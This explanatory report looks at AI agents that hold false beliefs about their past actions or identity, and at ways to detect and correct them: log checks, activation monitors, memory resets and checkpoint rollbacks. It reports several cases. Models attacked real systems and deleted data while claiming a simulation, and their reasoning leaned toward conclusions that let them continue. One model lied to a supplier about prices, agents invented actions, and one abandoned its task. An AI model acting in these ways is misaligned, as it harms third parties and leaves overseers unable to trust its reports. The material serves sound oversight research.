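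In the AI Village's egg game, a saboteur who told the other agents that it had only fixed bugs would contradict the log while following the rules. A checker with only the log could raise a false alarm, so it also needs the agent's current instructions.

A delay between announcing a tool call and making it can also cause a false alarm. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of similarities in how agents use tools, has rules for comparing the calls an agent announces with the calls it makes. An agent that writes "I will query the database" and then keeps reasoning has made an error only if the turn ends without the call.

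In one cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. This was a claim about its current status, because it concerned whether its actions could affect anyone. Anthropic later tested the transcript with a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the incident because it also concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it accepted Opus 4.5's account of the disputed messages.

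Such a monitor should probably look at the tool results before it reads the agent's explanation of them, which may make it harder to persuade. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without what came before it. They were much more likely than the original agent to read the results as coming from a real system. This evidence comes from one transcript, and Anthropic ran the experiment after the task was over.

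Records can be wrong as well. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* audited its task files and found that the answer stored as correct contradicted the request in 38% of the tasks where this could be verified. A mismatch between the agent's account and a record therefore shows that there is an error, but someone still has to find out whether the agent made it.

### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

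A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. At any one layer they form a long list, or vector, and researchers can look for meaningful directions in the space of these vectors. One such direction is the Assistant Axis, which tracks how closely a model resembles an AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed it for three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

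1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. With 240 questions per prompt, this gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model acting as itself.
2. Another model judged whether each answer took on the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't express it enough.
3. They averaged the activations over all the words in the remaining answers, which gave a vector for each role.
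4. They subtracted the mean of the fully played roles from the mean for the ordinary Assistant.

The result is a vector v, the Assistant Axis. If h is the model's activation vector at some moment, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis the model is. A higher value means the model is more like the Assistant.

One could compute a difference like this for almost any two sets of answers, so it matters that a separate analysis found a similar direction. The role vectors varied most along a direction with characters such as bards and leviathans at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The cosine similarity between this direction and v was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model (1 would mean the same direction). The roles' positions along it were also similar across all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

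The best evidence that the axis is related to claiming to be human comes from steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. When asked to act as a debugger and then asked its name, Qwen ordinarily answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. In the role of an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma, however, rarely took on human personas and more often took on nonhuman ones, so steering a model away from the Assistant doesn't necessarily make it claim to be a person.

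### What moves a model along the axis

To see what moves a model without steering, the researchers had other AI models play users in 100 conversations in each of four areas, each up to 15 turns long. Coding and writing conversations kept the models in the Assistant's range, with slight drift. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them much further away. This happened in all three models, regardless of which of three AI models played the user.

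The user's latest message had the most effect on where the model's next reply fell on the axis. A statistical summary of the message's content predicted much of the variation in that position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Models tended to move away from the Assistant when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, disclosed something painful or asked for a particular literary voice. Bounded tasks and technical questions kept them near it. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker in insider information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into its normal range.

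An operator therefore can't treat a low projection as a sign of a false belief. Instructions to play a role also lower it, so assigned role-play would cause false alarms here, as it does in the log check. Distance from the Assistant also doesn't show how harmful the answers will be. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

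Lu and colleagues also used the axis to intervene. Their method, activation capping, leaves the model alone until its projection falls below a threshold τ, then raises the projection back to τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length one, τ is 5 and the current projection is 3. The smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v to h, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection were 7, the smaller number would be 0 and h would stay the same.

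To choose τ, the researchers tried four percentiles of the projections from 912,000 answers. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving ability. They say this is also roughly the average for Assistant answers, so the cap holds a model to about its typical value. Capping a single layer wasn't enough. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

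With these settings, harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that gave the models a persona to try to make them misbehave. Performance didn't suffer on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Many harmful replies remained, though, because without capping the prompts had succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. If a model gave harmful answers to 80 prompts in 100, a 60% reduction would still leave 32. The researchers also chose the settings using these same measures, so a fresh test might show a smaller benefit.

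Capping may not correct what a model claims to be, either. When the researchers replayed the insider-trading conversation with capping on, Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused the harmful requests. This would be a partial success at best for an agent with a false self-model, which might behave well but still tell customers that it was coming in person, wearing a blazer.

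The bigger problem for agents is that the models stayed near their default during coding and other bounded tasks, which take up most of a working agent's time. An agent can falsely say that it has emailed a supplier while sounding entirely like an assistant, and nothing in the study suggests that its projection would drop when it did. Even a claim to be human might not lower the projection much if the imagined human is a helpful professional. When the researchers took models that hadn't yet had assistant training and steered them towards the Assistant end, the models wrote more like therapists and consultants. A polite human shopkeeper might also be quite close to the Assistant, though nobody measured Claudius's projection.

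The study also used simulated conversations, not long tasks with tools, and none of its three models was a frontier or reasoning model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the projection could be used to detect drift in deployed models as it happens, but leave this to future work. Operators who rent access to a closed model can't read its activations, so they couldn't use this method themselves.

### Persona drift in long coding sessions

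Persona drift is a gradual or sudden move away from a model's usual character. The most thorough study of it in long-running agents is *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 57 real sessions from users of Claude Code and Codex, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At various points, the researchers copied the agent's context, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that one question couldn't affect the answer to the next.

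They asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure as the real session. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For example, a model that would normally disclaim any preference might answer "Python" after drifting. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. In a session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

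Drift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Shortening the context didn't remove it. Across 169 such events, the gap changed by an average of 0.03 points. An operator who waits for an agent to get steadily stranger over a week may therefore be looking for the wrong pattern.

This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model near its default. But the two studies used different models, and Lu and colleagues measured activations during coding, while the other study measured answers to personal questions asked afterwards. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) takes Lu and colleagues' results to mean that drift depends largely on current input, and a question about one's favourite language is the kind of input that would cause drift. The content of the session must also have made some difference, because the models answered the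 same question more like assistants when it followed filler.

*ContextEcho*'s results are weak evidence about false self-beliefs. Answers to questions about the model's identity scored near the maximum after both real sessions and filler, and the changes were mostly in tone and willingness to express preferences. The measured effect also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the tested model, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points, but in a panel of five judges, some averages were above zero and others below. In addition, most of the 23 models were given a session produced by a Claude model rather than their own history.

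The method is still worth borrowing, because questioning an agent directly can add to its false story, as it did with the GPT-5 agent's imaginary shopping script. If an operator questions a copy instead, anything new the copy makes up is discarded with it. The operator should ask about specific past actions and compare the answers with the log, since an agent that is badly wrong about what it did yesterday may well answer "Are you an AI?" correctly.

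*Nautilus Compass* (2026) is designed to run during the task and needs no access to activations. Its targets include coding agents that invent past agreements with their users. It measures how closely text resembles examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, turns the difference into a drift score, and inserts a rating (aligned, neutral or deviating) into the agent's context for that turn. This could catch a bad habit that resembles the examples. But "we agreed on Tuesday to skip the tests" reads the same whether it is true or false, so detecting invented agreements requires checking the conversation log.

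Any drift score also needs a sensible threshold, because two runs of a healthy agent will differ. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a difference in behaviour as drift only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same set-up. The paper is about replacing the model underneath an agent, but its rule would work here too.

### The cost of finding out late

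Claude Mythos 5's exercise was one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. They involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded it was a full replica. It broke into outside accounts before it realised its mistake and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

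Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it was authorised to do. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A monitor could have checked this assumption against a list of permitted targets, but none of the instructions specified which systems were in scope.

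The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company came across its transcripts only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found no other cases as severe, but it came too late to do more than establish what had happened.

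It isn't clear how many of these were honest mistakes. Anthropic at first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Analyses of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Reading the model's internal activity gave only a hint about whether it was sincere, even with full access to the model and plenty of time.

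Operators don't have to settle that question if they check risky actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic's September assessment, its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main ones. Anthropic was testing its own monitors, though, on incidents it already knew about. A classifier that looks for attacks also wouldn't detect that an agent wrongly believes it has paid an invoice. Only a check against the payment records would catch that error.

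## Clearing the agent's memory

When a check against the records reveals a false claim, the operator can try to remove it from the text the agent reads. This works only if the operator finds every copy. An agent that wrongly believes it has emailed a supplier may have said so in its recent messages, in a summary of older ones and in its saved notes, and any copy left behind could bring the belief back.

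### Four kinds of reset

A new session empties the context window but normally keeps the saved notes. It would remove a false claim that the agent made only in conversation, but not Claudius's imaginary meeting with security, which was in its notes. The agent also loses anything useful that it hadn't saved, such as a half-finished plan.

Software that trims the context window usually drops the oldest messages to make room for new ones, so the latest repetition of a false claim stays in. An operator can cut the newest messages instead. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, the software cuts the history back to the point of recovery and adds a short notice that the environment has been recovered. Without such a notice, an agent might repeat an action it no longer has any record of.

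Rewriting a summary replaces older messages with a shorter account of them. Letta, which builds agents with long-lasting memory, has its terminal agent do this when the window passes about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A false claim may survive several rewrites, as with the email to the supplier. An operator who knows which claim is false can edit the summary by hand.

Wiping notes deletes some or all of the agent's persistent memory. It can remove false beliefs that the other three miss, but it may also delete supplier addresses, promises to customers and lessons from earlier mistakes. A milder option is to tidy the notes. Letta tests its agents both with their original, often messy, memories and with cleaned-up copies that have less duplication and a simpler structure. Tidying alone won't correct a false belief, though. If the notes contain five copies of a false statement that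 the agent emailed the supplier, removing the duplicates still leaves one for the agent to read.

| Reset | What it removes | Where a false belief can survive | What else the agent may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The whole context window | Saved notes | Unsaved plans and details |
| Trimmed window | The oldest or newest messages | The remaining messages, saved notes | Early instructions, or the record of recent actions |
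| Rewritten summary | The original wording of older messages | The summary itself, saved notes | Doubts and reasons |
| Wiped notes | Some or all persistent memory | The current context window | Contacts, promises and past lessons |

A full reset clears both the context window and the agent's notes. A partial reset keeps some of this text, which the agent then has to use. Letta has found that some models treat their stored memory as external notes or as something implanted in them, so an agent may not act on its old notes even when they are accurate.

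### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on how long-running agents get stuck. In it, agents run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and collects its earnings. Another AI model writes the suppliers' replies, and a second agent does the physical jobs, such as putting drinks in the machine.

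At each step, the main agent reads the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It can also save notes in a scratchpad, in a table of labelled entries, and in a searchable database. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model, each lasting up to 2,000 messages. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who did the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

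Most of these failures began when the agent assumed, on the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, that the goods had already arrived. It told the second agent to stock the machine, which produced an error because the delivery came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but agents often invented an explanation for the error and acted on it.

### The agent that closed its business

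In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent also mistakenly thought it would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was failing to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure, and then announced that the business was closing.

The simulation kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet took this as theft from a business it had shut down, and reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. By its own count it had lost $24 and still had $476, so it could easily have kept trading.

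Whenever the agent failed to use a tool, the software sent the same sentence: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." Sonnet replied that the business was dead, that it had surrendered its assets to the FBI and that no mission could continue. After another prompt it produced a mock criminal database entry that listed continuing a "non-existent mission" among possible crimes. It later declared the business "metaphysically impossible" under the laws of physics, and its reply to the last prompt, at message 1,076, was empty.

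The prompt contained no information about whether the business was open, why restocking had failed or what the fee was for, so it gave Sonnet no new reason to revise its belief. Sonnet interpreted the prompts as further attempts to interfere with a business it believed was closed. This run is some evidence that repeating an instruction, as operators will probably be tempted to do when an agent refuses to work, can reinforce the false belief.

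A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent received the same prompt and eventually recovered. At message 245 it wrote that its business had failed and it could no longer continue. By message 970 it was begging for something to do and offering to write a screenplay about a vending machine. It then began a third-person story about itself, in which a listless agent reluctantly checked its inbox.

At message 1,081, Gemini noticed the date on an email it had seen before. The email had arrived after Gemini tried to restock the machine, so the products must have come later than it had thought. Gemini then asked the second agent to restock and made some sales.

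Gemini took more than 800 messages to get from declaring failure to noticing the date. The prompts may have kept it going until it reread the right email, but they can't have included an explanation of what was wrong. Claudius also recovered after noticing a date, but it only used April Fool's Day as an excuse for its behaviour, while Gemini's email was evidence about a particular mistake. Gemini may still have partly invented its account of its past, since the command it remembered using, "force_stock_machine()", isn't among the tools that Backlund and Petersson describe.

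Both runs used models that are now old, and nobody cleared either agent's memory. Backlund and Petersson say that agents rarely recovered from such tangents. Gemini did recover without a reset, but far too late to be much use to a real shop.

### Whether newer models still break down

Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, has replaced the benchmark with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent has a simulated year to build up its bank balance. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and a longer context window, which is 69,000 tokens according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark. The benchmark is still one of the longest tests available. A slide from a talk by Petersson, described by AI Engineer (2026), lists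 2,000 turns for it and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown.

The best models now get through the year without any obvious collapse. Andon Labs says they tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. They still miss profitable deals, but that is very different from reporting their own vending machine to the FBI. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

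Smaller false beliefs about the past remain common. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models misremember prices all the time. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this test, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. A memory reset would not fix a deliberate lie like that, and it might make the next one harder to detect by removing the true prices from the record.

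Full breakdowns are probably now rare among the leading models, but no one seems to have published a count, and an average over five or six runs could easily miss a breakdown that happens once in a hundred runs. Weaker models may still be vulnerable. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, down from the $500 it started with, but Andon Labs doesn't say whether false beliefs caused the loss.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of a newer case, in which Claude Fable 5.2 correctly suspected all year that it was being tested. When a supplier went out of business, Fable thought it was a trap. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th.

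Fable was right that it was in a test, and it recalled details of the benchmark's research paper, including the price figures behind each product. It probably learned these in training, so it might work out again that it was in a test even if an operator cleared its context window and notes every day.

### Memory size and the end of sales

Backlund and Petersson also varied how much history an agent could read. They ran GPT-4o mini five times at each of three window sizes (10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens), and the agents with larger windows earned less. They found no significant difference in how much the agents used their note-taking tools.

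A shorter window may help because it gets rid of mistakes sooner, but models may also do worse with longer input even when nothing in it is false. Separating these explanations requires changing only the length of the input, as Chroma, a database company, tried to do when it tested 18 models on tasks of constant difficulty. The vending business test can't separate them because a larger window there also contains more of the agent's own errors. Its result is also weak evidence because it comes from one small model whose runs varied greatly, and it measures money rather than false beliefs.

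To see whether long input alone could explain the failures, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which the window filled up with the average day on which sales stopped, for each of nine models. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its window filled up, when its input was no longer growing. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input can't be the whole explanation.

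However, the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but took 111 days to fill its window. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum results are also identical, for both money and units sold, which suggests that its figures come from only one run.

The higher number doesn't prove that full windows cause breakdowns either, because some models use fewer messages per simulated day and would tend to fill the window later and stop selling later. In seven of the nine cases, sales stopped after the window had filled. That could be because agents get into trouble once old messages start to disappear, or because they get into trouble eventually anyway. So an operator can't tell from these figures whether to expect a breakdown when the window fills, or whether a smaller window would prevent one.

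### Repeating a belief after the evidence has gone

A false belief could outlast its evidence because the agent keeps restating it. Suppose an agent misreads an inventory report on Monday and writes every day that its supplier has cheated it. By Friday the report may have dropped out of the context window, but a recent copy of the accusation will still be there. Trimming old messages would then make things worse, because it would remove the report that could expose the mistake but keep the accusation.

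A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its inventory once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. By then it was complaining of 77 consecutive days of fees. Haiku's context window filled after 32 days on average, so the original check had probably dropped out of it, while the latest threats were certainly still there.

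In a simulation, an o3-mini agent began writing that it was using a tool to advance to the next day, but it only typed the tool's name in an ordinary sentence and never called the tool. It repeated this mistake for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Its context window must have gradually filled with examples of the mistake, and a model tends to continue the pattern in its input.

The FBI run is weaker evidence for this idea than it looks. Sonnet took an average of 51 days to fill its context window, and this run covered only 18, so the failed attempt to restock may have stayed in the window throughout. The agent also got what looked like new evidence each time the simulation charged another fee. Haiku was paying fees too.

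A better test would be to copy an agent in the middle of a breakdown, delete the agent's own claims from one copy and the early tool results from another, and let both continue. Backlund and Petersson didn't do this. Their closest experiment compared window sizes, and even the agents with 10,000-token windows got worse over time. That result is consistent with the idea that repetition sustains false beliefs, but also with many other explanations.

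### False lessons that survived every restart

Dixit and colleagues came closer to a direct test by wiping an agent's notes. They studied Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The tasks were text-based household chores from the ALFWorld benchmark. After each failure, the simulated house reset and the agent received the correct instructions again, but it kept its reflections.

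To find agents that had stopped learning, Dixit and colleagues defined the Reflection Repetition Rate, or RRR:

RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) ÷ (all reflections after the first)

A reflection is a near copy if its text has a similarity of at least 0.85 to an earlier reflection, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies, its memory has an RRR of 3/4, or 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when its RRR is 0.5 or more.

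They applied this to existing logs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. It had failed at least once on 50 tasks, and on 16 of these its memory was frozen. None of the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to be handling. In one task, the agent was supposed to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent was wrong about its own assignment, even though it was given the correct one at the start of every attempt.

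Restarting the house couldn't help because the false belief was in the agent's notes, so Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the notes before each attempt. The agent solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, though they had taken seven and eight attempts with notes. This is good evidence that the lessons in its notes had kept it stuck on those two tasks. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts.

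They then tried replacing the agent's self-diagnosis with facts extracted by a program. The program searched the log for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent kept repeating. It put them into the prompt for the next reflection, along with the task. The results on the 16 tasks were:

| | Agent's own diagnosis | Facts extracted by program |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections that named the right object | 0 of 121 | 134 of 156 (86%) |
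| Average RRR | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Tasks solved within ten attempts | 0 of 16, as reported | 3 of 16 |

The reflections improved much more than the performance did. One reason is that the new prompt restated the task and included an instruction to name exact objects, which directly produced part of the rise to 86%. The third solved task is more encouraging. The agent had been following a plan from a different house and acting as though it were somewhere it wasn't. After the program flagged an action that had done nothing, the agent looked elsewhere and finished the task, which it had failed when its notes were wiped.

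With ordinary reflections, GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 but solved only two of the 16 tasks. It also made new kinds of mistakes. In one task, it entered pieces of its written plan into the game as if they were commands, and did so for nine attempts. An operator who checked only whether the agent could state its assignment would have thought it had recovered.

The "0 of 16" in the table seems to conflict with the other results. Dixit and colleagues also say the agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the frozen tasks, and they list 12 of the 16 at nine attempts or fewer. If those numbers are right, GPT-3.5 Turbo eventually solved most of the tasks despite its false notes, and ten of those 12 went unsolved once the notes were gone. The original runs came from older logs, so other differences might explain this. But the study can't show that wiping notes is better overall,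 only that it probably helped in two cases.

On programming problems, extracting facts brought no overall gain. The agent solved two of four stuck problems with its original reflections and two with the program's help. One of the latter two was a new success, but the agent solved it on the first attempt, before writing any reflections. It also failed a problem it had solved before.

Dixit and colleagues suspect that memory freezes because the agent learns only whether it passed or failed. Memory froze in 17% of the programming problems that needed reflections, where a failed test shows what went wrong, compared with 32% to 82% in three sets of tasks with pass-or-fail feedback. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If they are right, it would help explain why the prompt to continue did so little in the vending business, since that prompt gave the agent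 even less information than a "fail".

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar approach for software agents in *Debugging the Debuggers*. Their system turns the records of a failed run into structured evidence and a diagnosis, which it uses to guide the next attempt. An operator clearing an agent's notes could do the same on a small scale, for example by replacing "emailed the supplier" with "email tool returned an error on 3 March; nothing in the sent-mail folder". This takes more work than deleting the line, but it leaves the agent less to guess about.

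### Starting again in a mess

An agent with an empty context window may still have to work with the results of its earlier mistakes. The benchmark *Recovery-Bench* separates the effects of those results from the effects of what is in the context window. It took command-line tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed and gave them to other models, which started from the files and settings that GPT-4o mini had left behind.

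Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports that models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks when starting fresh and 11.2% when starting from a failed attempt, a relative drop of 57%. GPT-5, which solved 20.2% from a fresh start, ranked first at recovery, while Claude 4 Sonnet, the best from a fresh start at 34.8%, ranked third. An operator therefore can't assume that the most capable model in ordinary tests will also be the best at recovering from a failed attempt.

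Some of the drop may reflect which tasks were left. The benchmark uses only attempts that GPT-4o mini failed, so easy tasks that it solved drop out, and the remaining ones are probably harder than average. A second comparison avoids this problem by varying what the models were told about the failed attempt:

- With only the changed files and settings, the models did worse than from a fresh start.
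- With a summary of the earlier actions as well, they did worse again.
- With the full history of those actions, they did worst of all.

This is the clearest evidence for clearing the context window, because the models did better without information about a failed attempt, even though it ought to be useful. The first result also shows the limit of a reset, since a model with no memory of the failure still had to deal with broken files. Fixing them requires restoring a saved state or repairing them by hand.

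The evidence is less direct for an agent with false beliefs about itself, because the recovering model was given the history of a different, weaker model and hadn't made the mistakes itself. An agent might rely on its own notes more than on another model's, or it might recognise its own errors more easily. The evidence also comes from 2025 models.

A more recent study, *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reuses some of the same failures but doesn't settle whether newer models are better at recovering. It tested three GPT-5.6 models on 12 failed states from the benchmark. The agents could retry, check the current result or hand over to a replacement agent. In the comparison based on one trial of each option, the success rates on separate test runs were between 1.4% and 8.3%. But in 487 of the 864 runs the model failed to follow the experiment's protocol,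 and most runs never reached the final check. The low scores are therefore better evidence of whether the models fitted this set-up than of how well they recover.

### How much to clear

Clearing less text preserves more useful memory but makes it more likely that a copy of the false belief survives. *When to Intervene?* (2026) gives some reason to worry that correcting an agent only partly may help little. It examined 727 runs in which agents made errors and had the chance to recover unaided. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none.

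So partial recovery was no better than no recovery. Harder tasks probably lead to both more errors and more failures, so the figures don't prove that success depends on fixing the last error. They also cover errors in general, not memory resets. Still, if an agent believes it emailed a supplier, the supplier agreed to a discount and the goods are on their way, deleting only the first belief may achieve little.

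In the same study, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Having fixed a mistake seems to help an agent fix it again, and a full reset would erase that experience. It might be better to keep a short, accurate record of what went wrong and how to check for it.

For most false claims about past actions, then, a reasonable approach would be to start a new session with corrected notes:

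1. Search the summary and notes for the false claim and for anything that depends on it, such as "supplier contacted" or "the supplier is slow to reply".
2. Replace those lines with facts from the action log or other outside records, and keep the notes that have nothing to do with the mistake.
3. Start a new session with the corrected notes and the original task instructions.
4. If false claims run all through the notes, wipe them and rebuild the essential ones from outside records.

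Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. An operator could estimate how much each option would set back the task with the method of *ContinuityBench*, which interrupts a task partway through and resumes it with no history, a summary, or a summary and the full history. The operator would then compare each version with an uninterrupted run. It would be worth trying this on an agent that is working normally before an emergency, since some jobs depend much more than others on details that exist only in the context window.

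The new session also needs an explanation of anything strange that the agent left behind. If an operator had wiped Sonnet's memory on the 18th day of its vending business, the new session would have started with an account losing $2 a day. It might also have found a formal notice of closure and a report to the FBI in its old emails. With no memory of writing them, it might reasonably have concluded that the business had closed.

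## Restoring an earlier saved state

Unlike a memory reset, a rollback can also restore the agent's files to match its memory. But it can't undo an email sent after the state was saved. The agent won't remember sending that email, so a careless rollback can replace the original false belief with a false belief that the email was never sent.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint may hold the conversation, the agent's notes, its files and its position in the task, or only some of these. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and described five in detail:

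| Tool | What it saves | When it saves | What restoring does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and the steps due next | After each round of steps | Resumes from the latest or an earlier checkpoint and reruns what followed |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | When a task finishes, by default | Resumes from the chosen checkpoint |
| Hermes | Project files | Before it changes files or runs a command it recognises as destructive | Restores files and removes the latest turn of the conversation |
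| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Restores the files, the history or both |
| E2B | A whole virtual computer, including running programs | When the developer's code asks for it | Starts a new copy of that computer |

Hermes or Cline would restore notes in the project folder, but not notes in an outside database.

Restoring only some of these parts can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent spends the afternoon writing a report in Cline, and its user then restores that morning's files but keeps the conversation. The conversation still shows that the agent finished the report, so the agent can wrongly believe that the report exists. Hermes carries a similar risk because it can restore much older files but removes only one turn of conversation.

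Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, avoids this by restoring files and chat history together. It automatically makes a checkpoint before processing each request, according to *Get an agent back on track*. Such features are common in coding tools but rare in research on agents with lasting memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Recovering from a crash or from a false belief

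After a crash, the saved state is normally sound. A program or machine has failed, but the agent's beliefs are no worse than before. The latest checkpoint is therefore the best one, because restoring it loses the least work.

Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes this kind of recovery. The software saves what the model had written before the interruption, then continues the reply or retries the unanswered message. If a tool call has no recorded result, the software marks it as an error by default, so that the model doesn't silently run it again. That default is sensible, but the call may have succeeded just before the interruption, and the agent could then wrongly conclude that it had failed.

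Crash recovery doesn't always work as documented, either. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks using fixed scripts and no language model. After a forced shutdown, LangGraph reran work it had already recorded as done. CrewAI also reran completed work after a restore, contrary to its documentation. All five frameworks behaved differently, so operators should test the one they use.

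After an agent forms a false belief, the latest checkpoint is often a bad choice because it may already contain the error, and agents recover poorly from such states. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had 12 models continue from 129 states saved just after an agent had made a mistake with a tool, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and in 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. Across all the models, the figures were 2% and 5%.

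These percentages understate what the models could do, since 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and nobody had found a fix for another 57. Most runs also continued another model's history. But the study gives a good reason to restore to a point before the error. For nine errors, Dokme and colleagues could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and in all nine it was at the mistaken action itself, so a checkpoint from one step later would have been too late.

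### Choosing a clean checkpoint

An informal test on Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggests that restoring the agent to just before the message in which it first states the false belief may not go back far enough.

In the test mentioned earlier, from *Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?*, restarting a chat from Sonnet 3.7's announcement that it had a secret produced more claims to be human. The announcement didn't mention being human. In the original chat, Sonnet 3.7 made that claim only after a user asked what the secret was.

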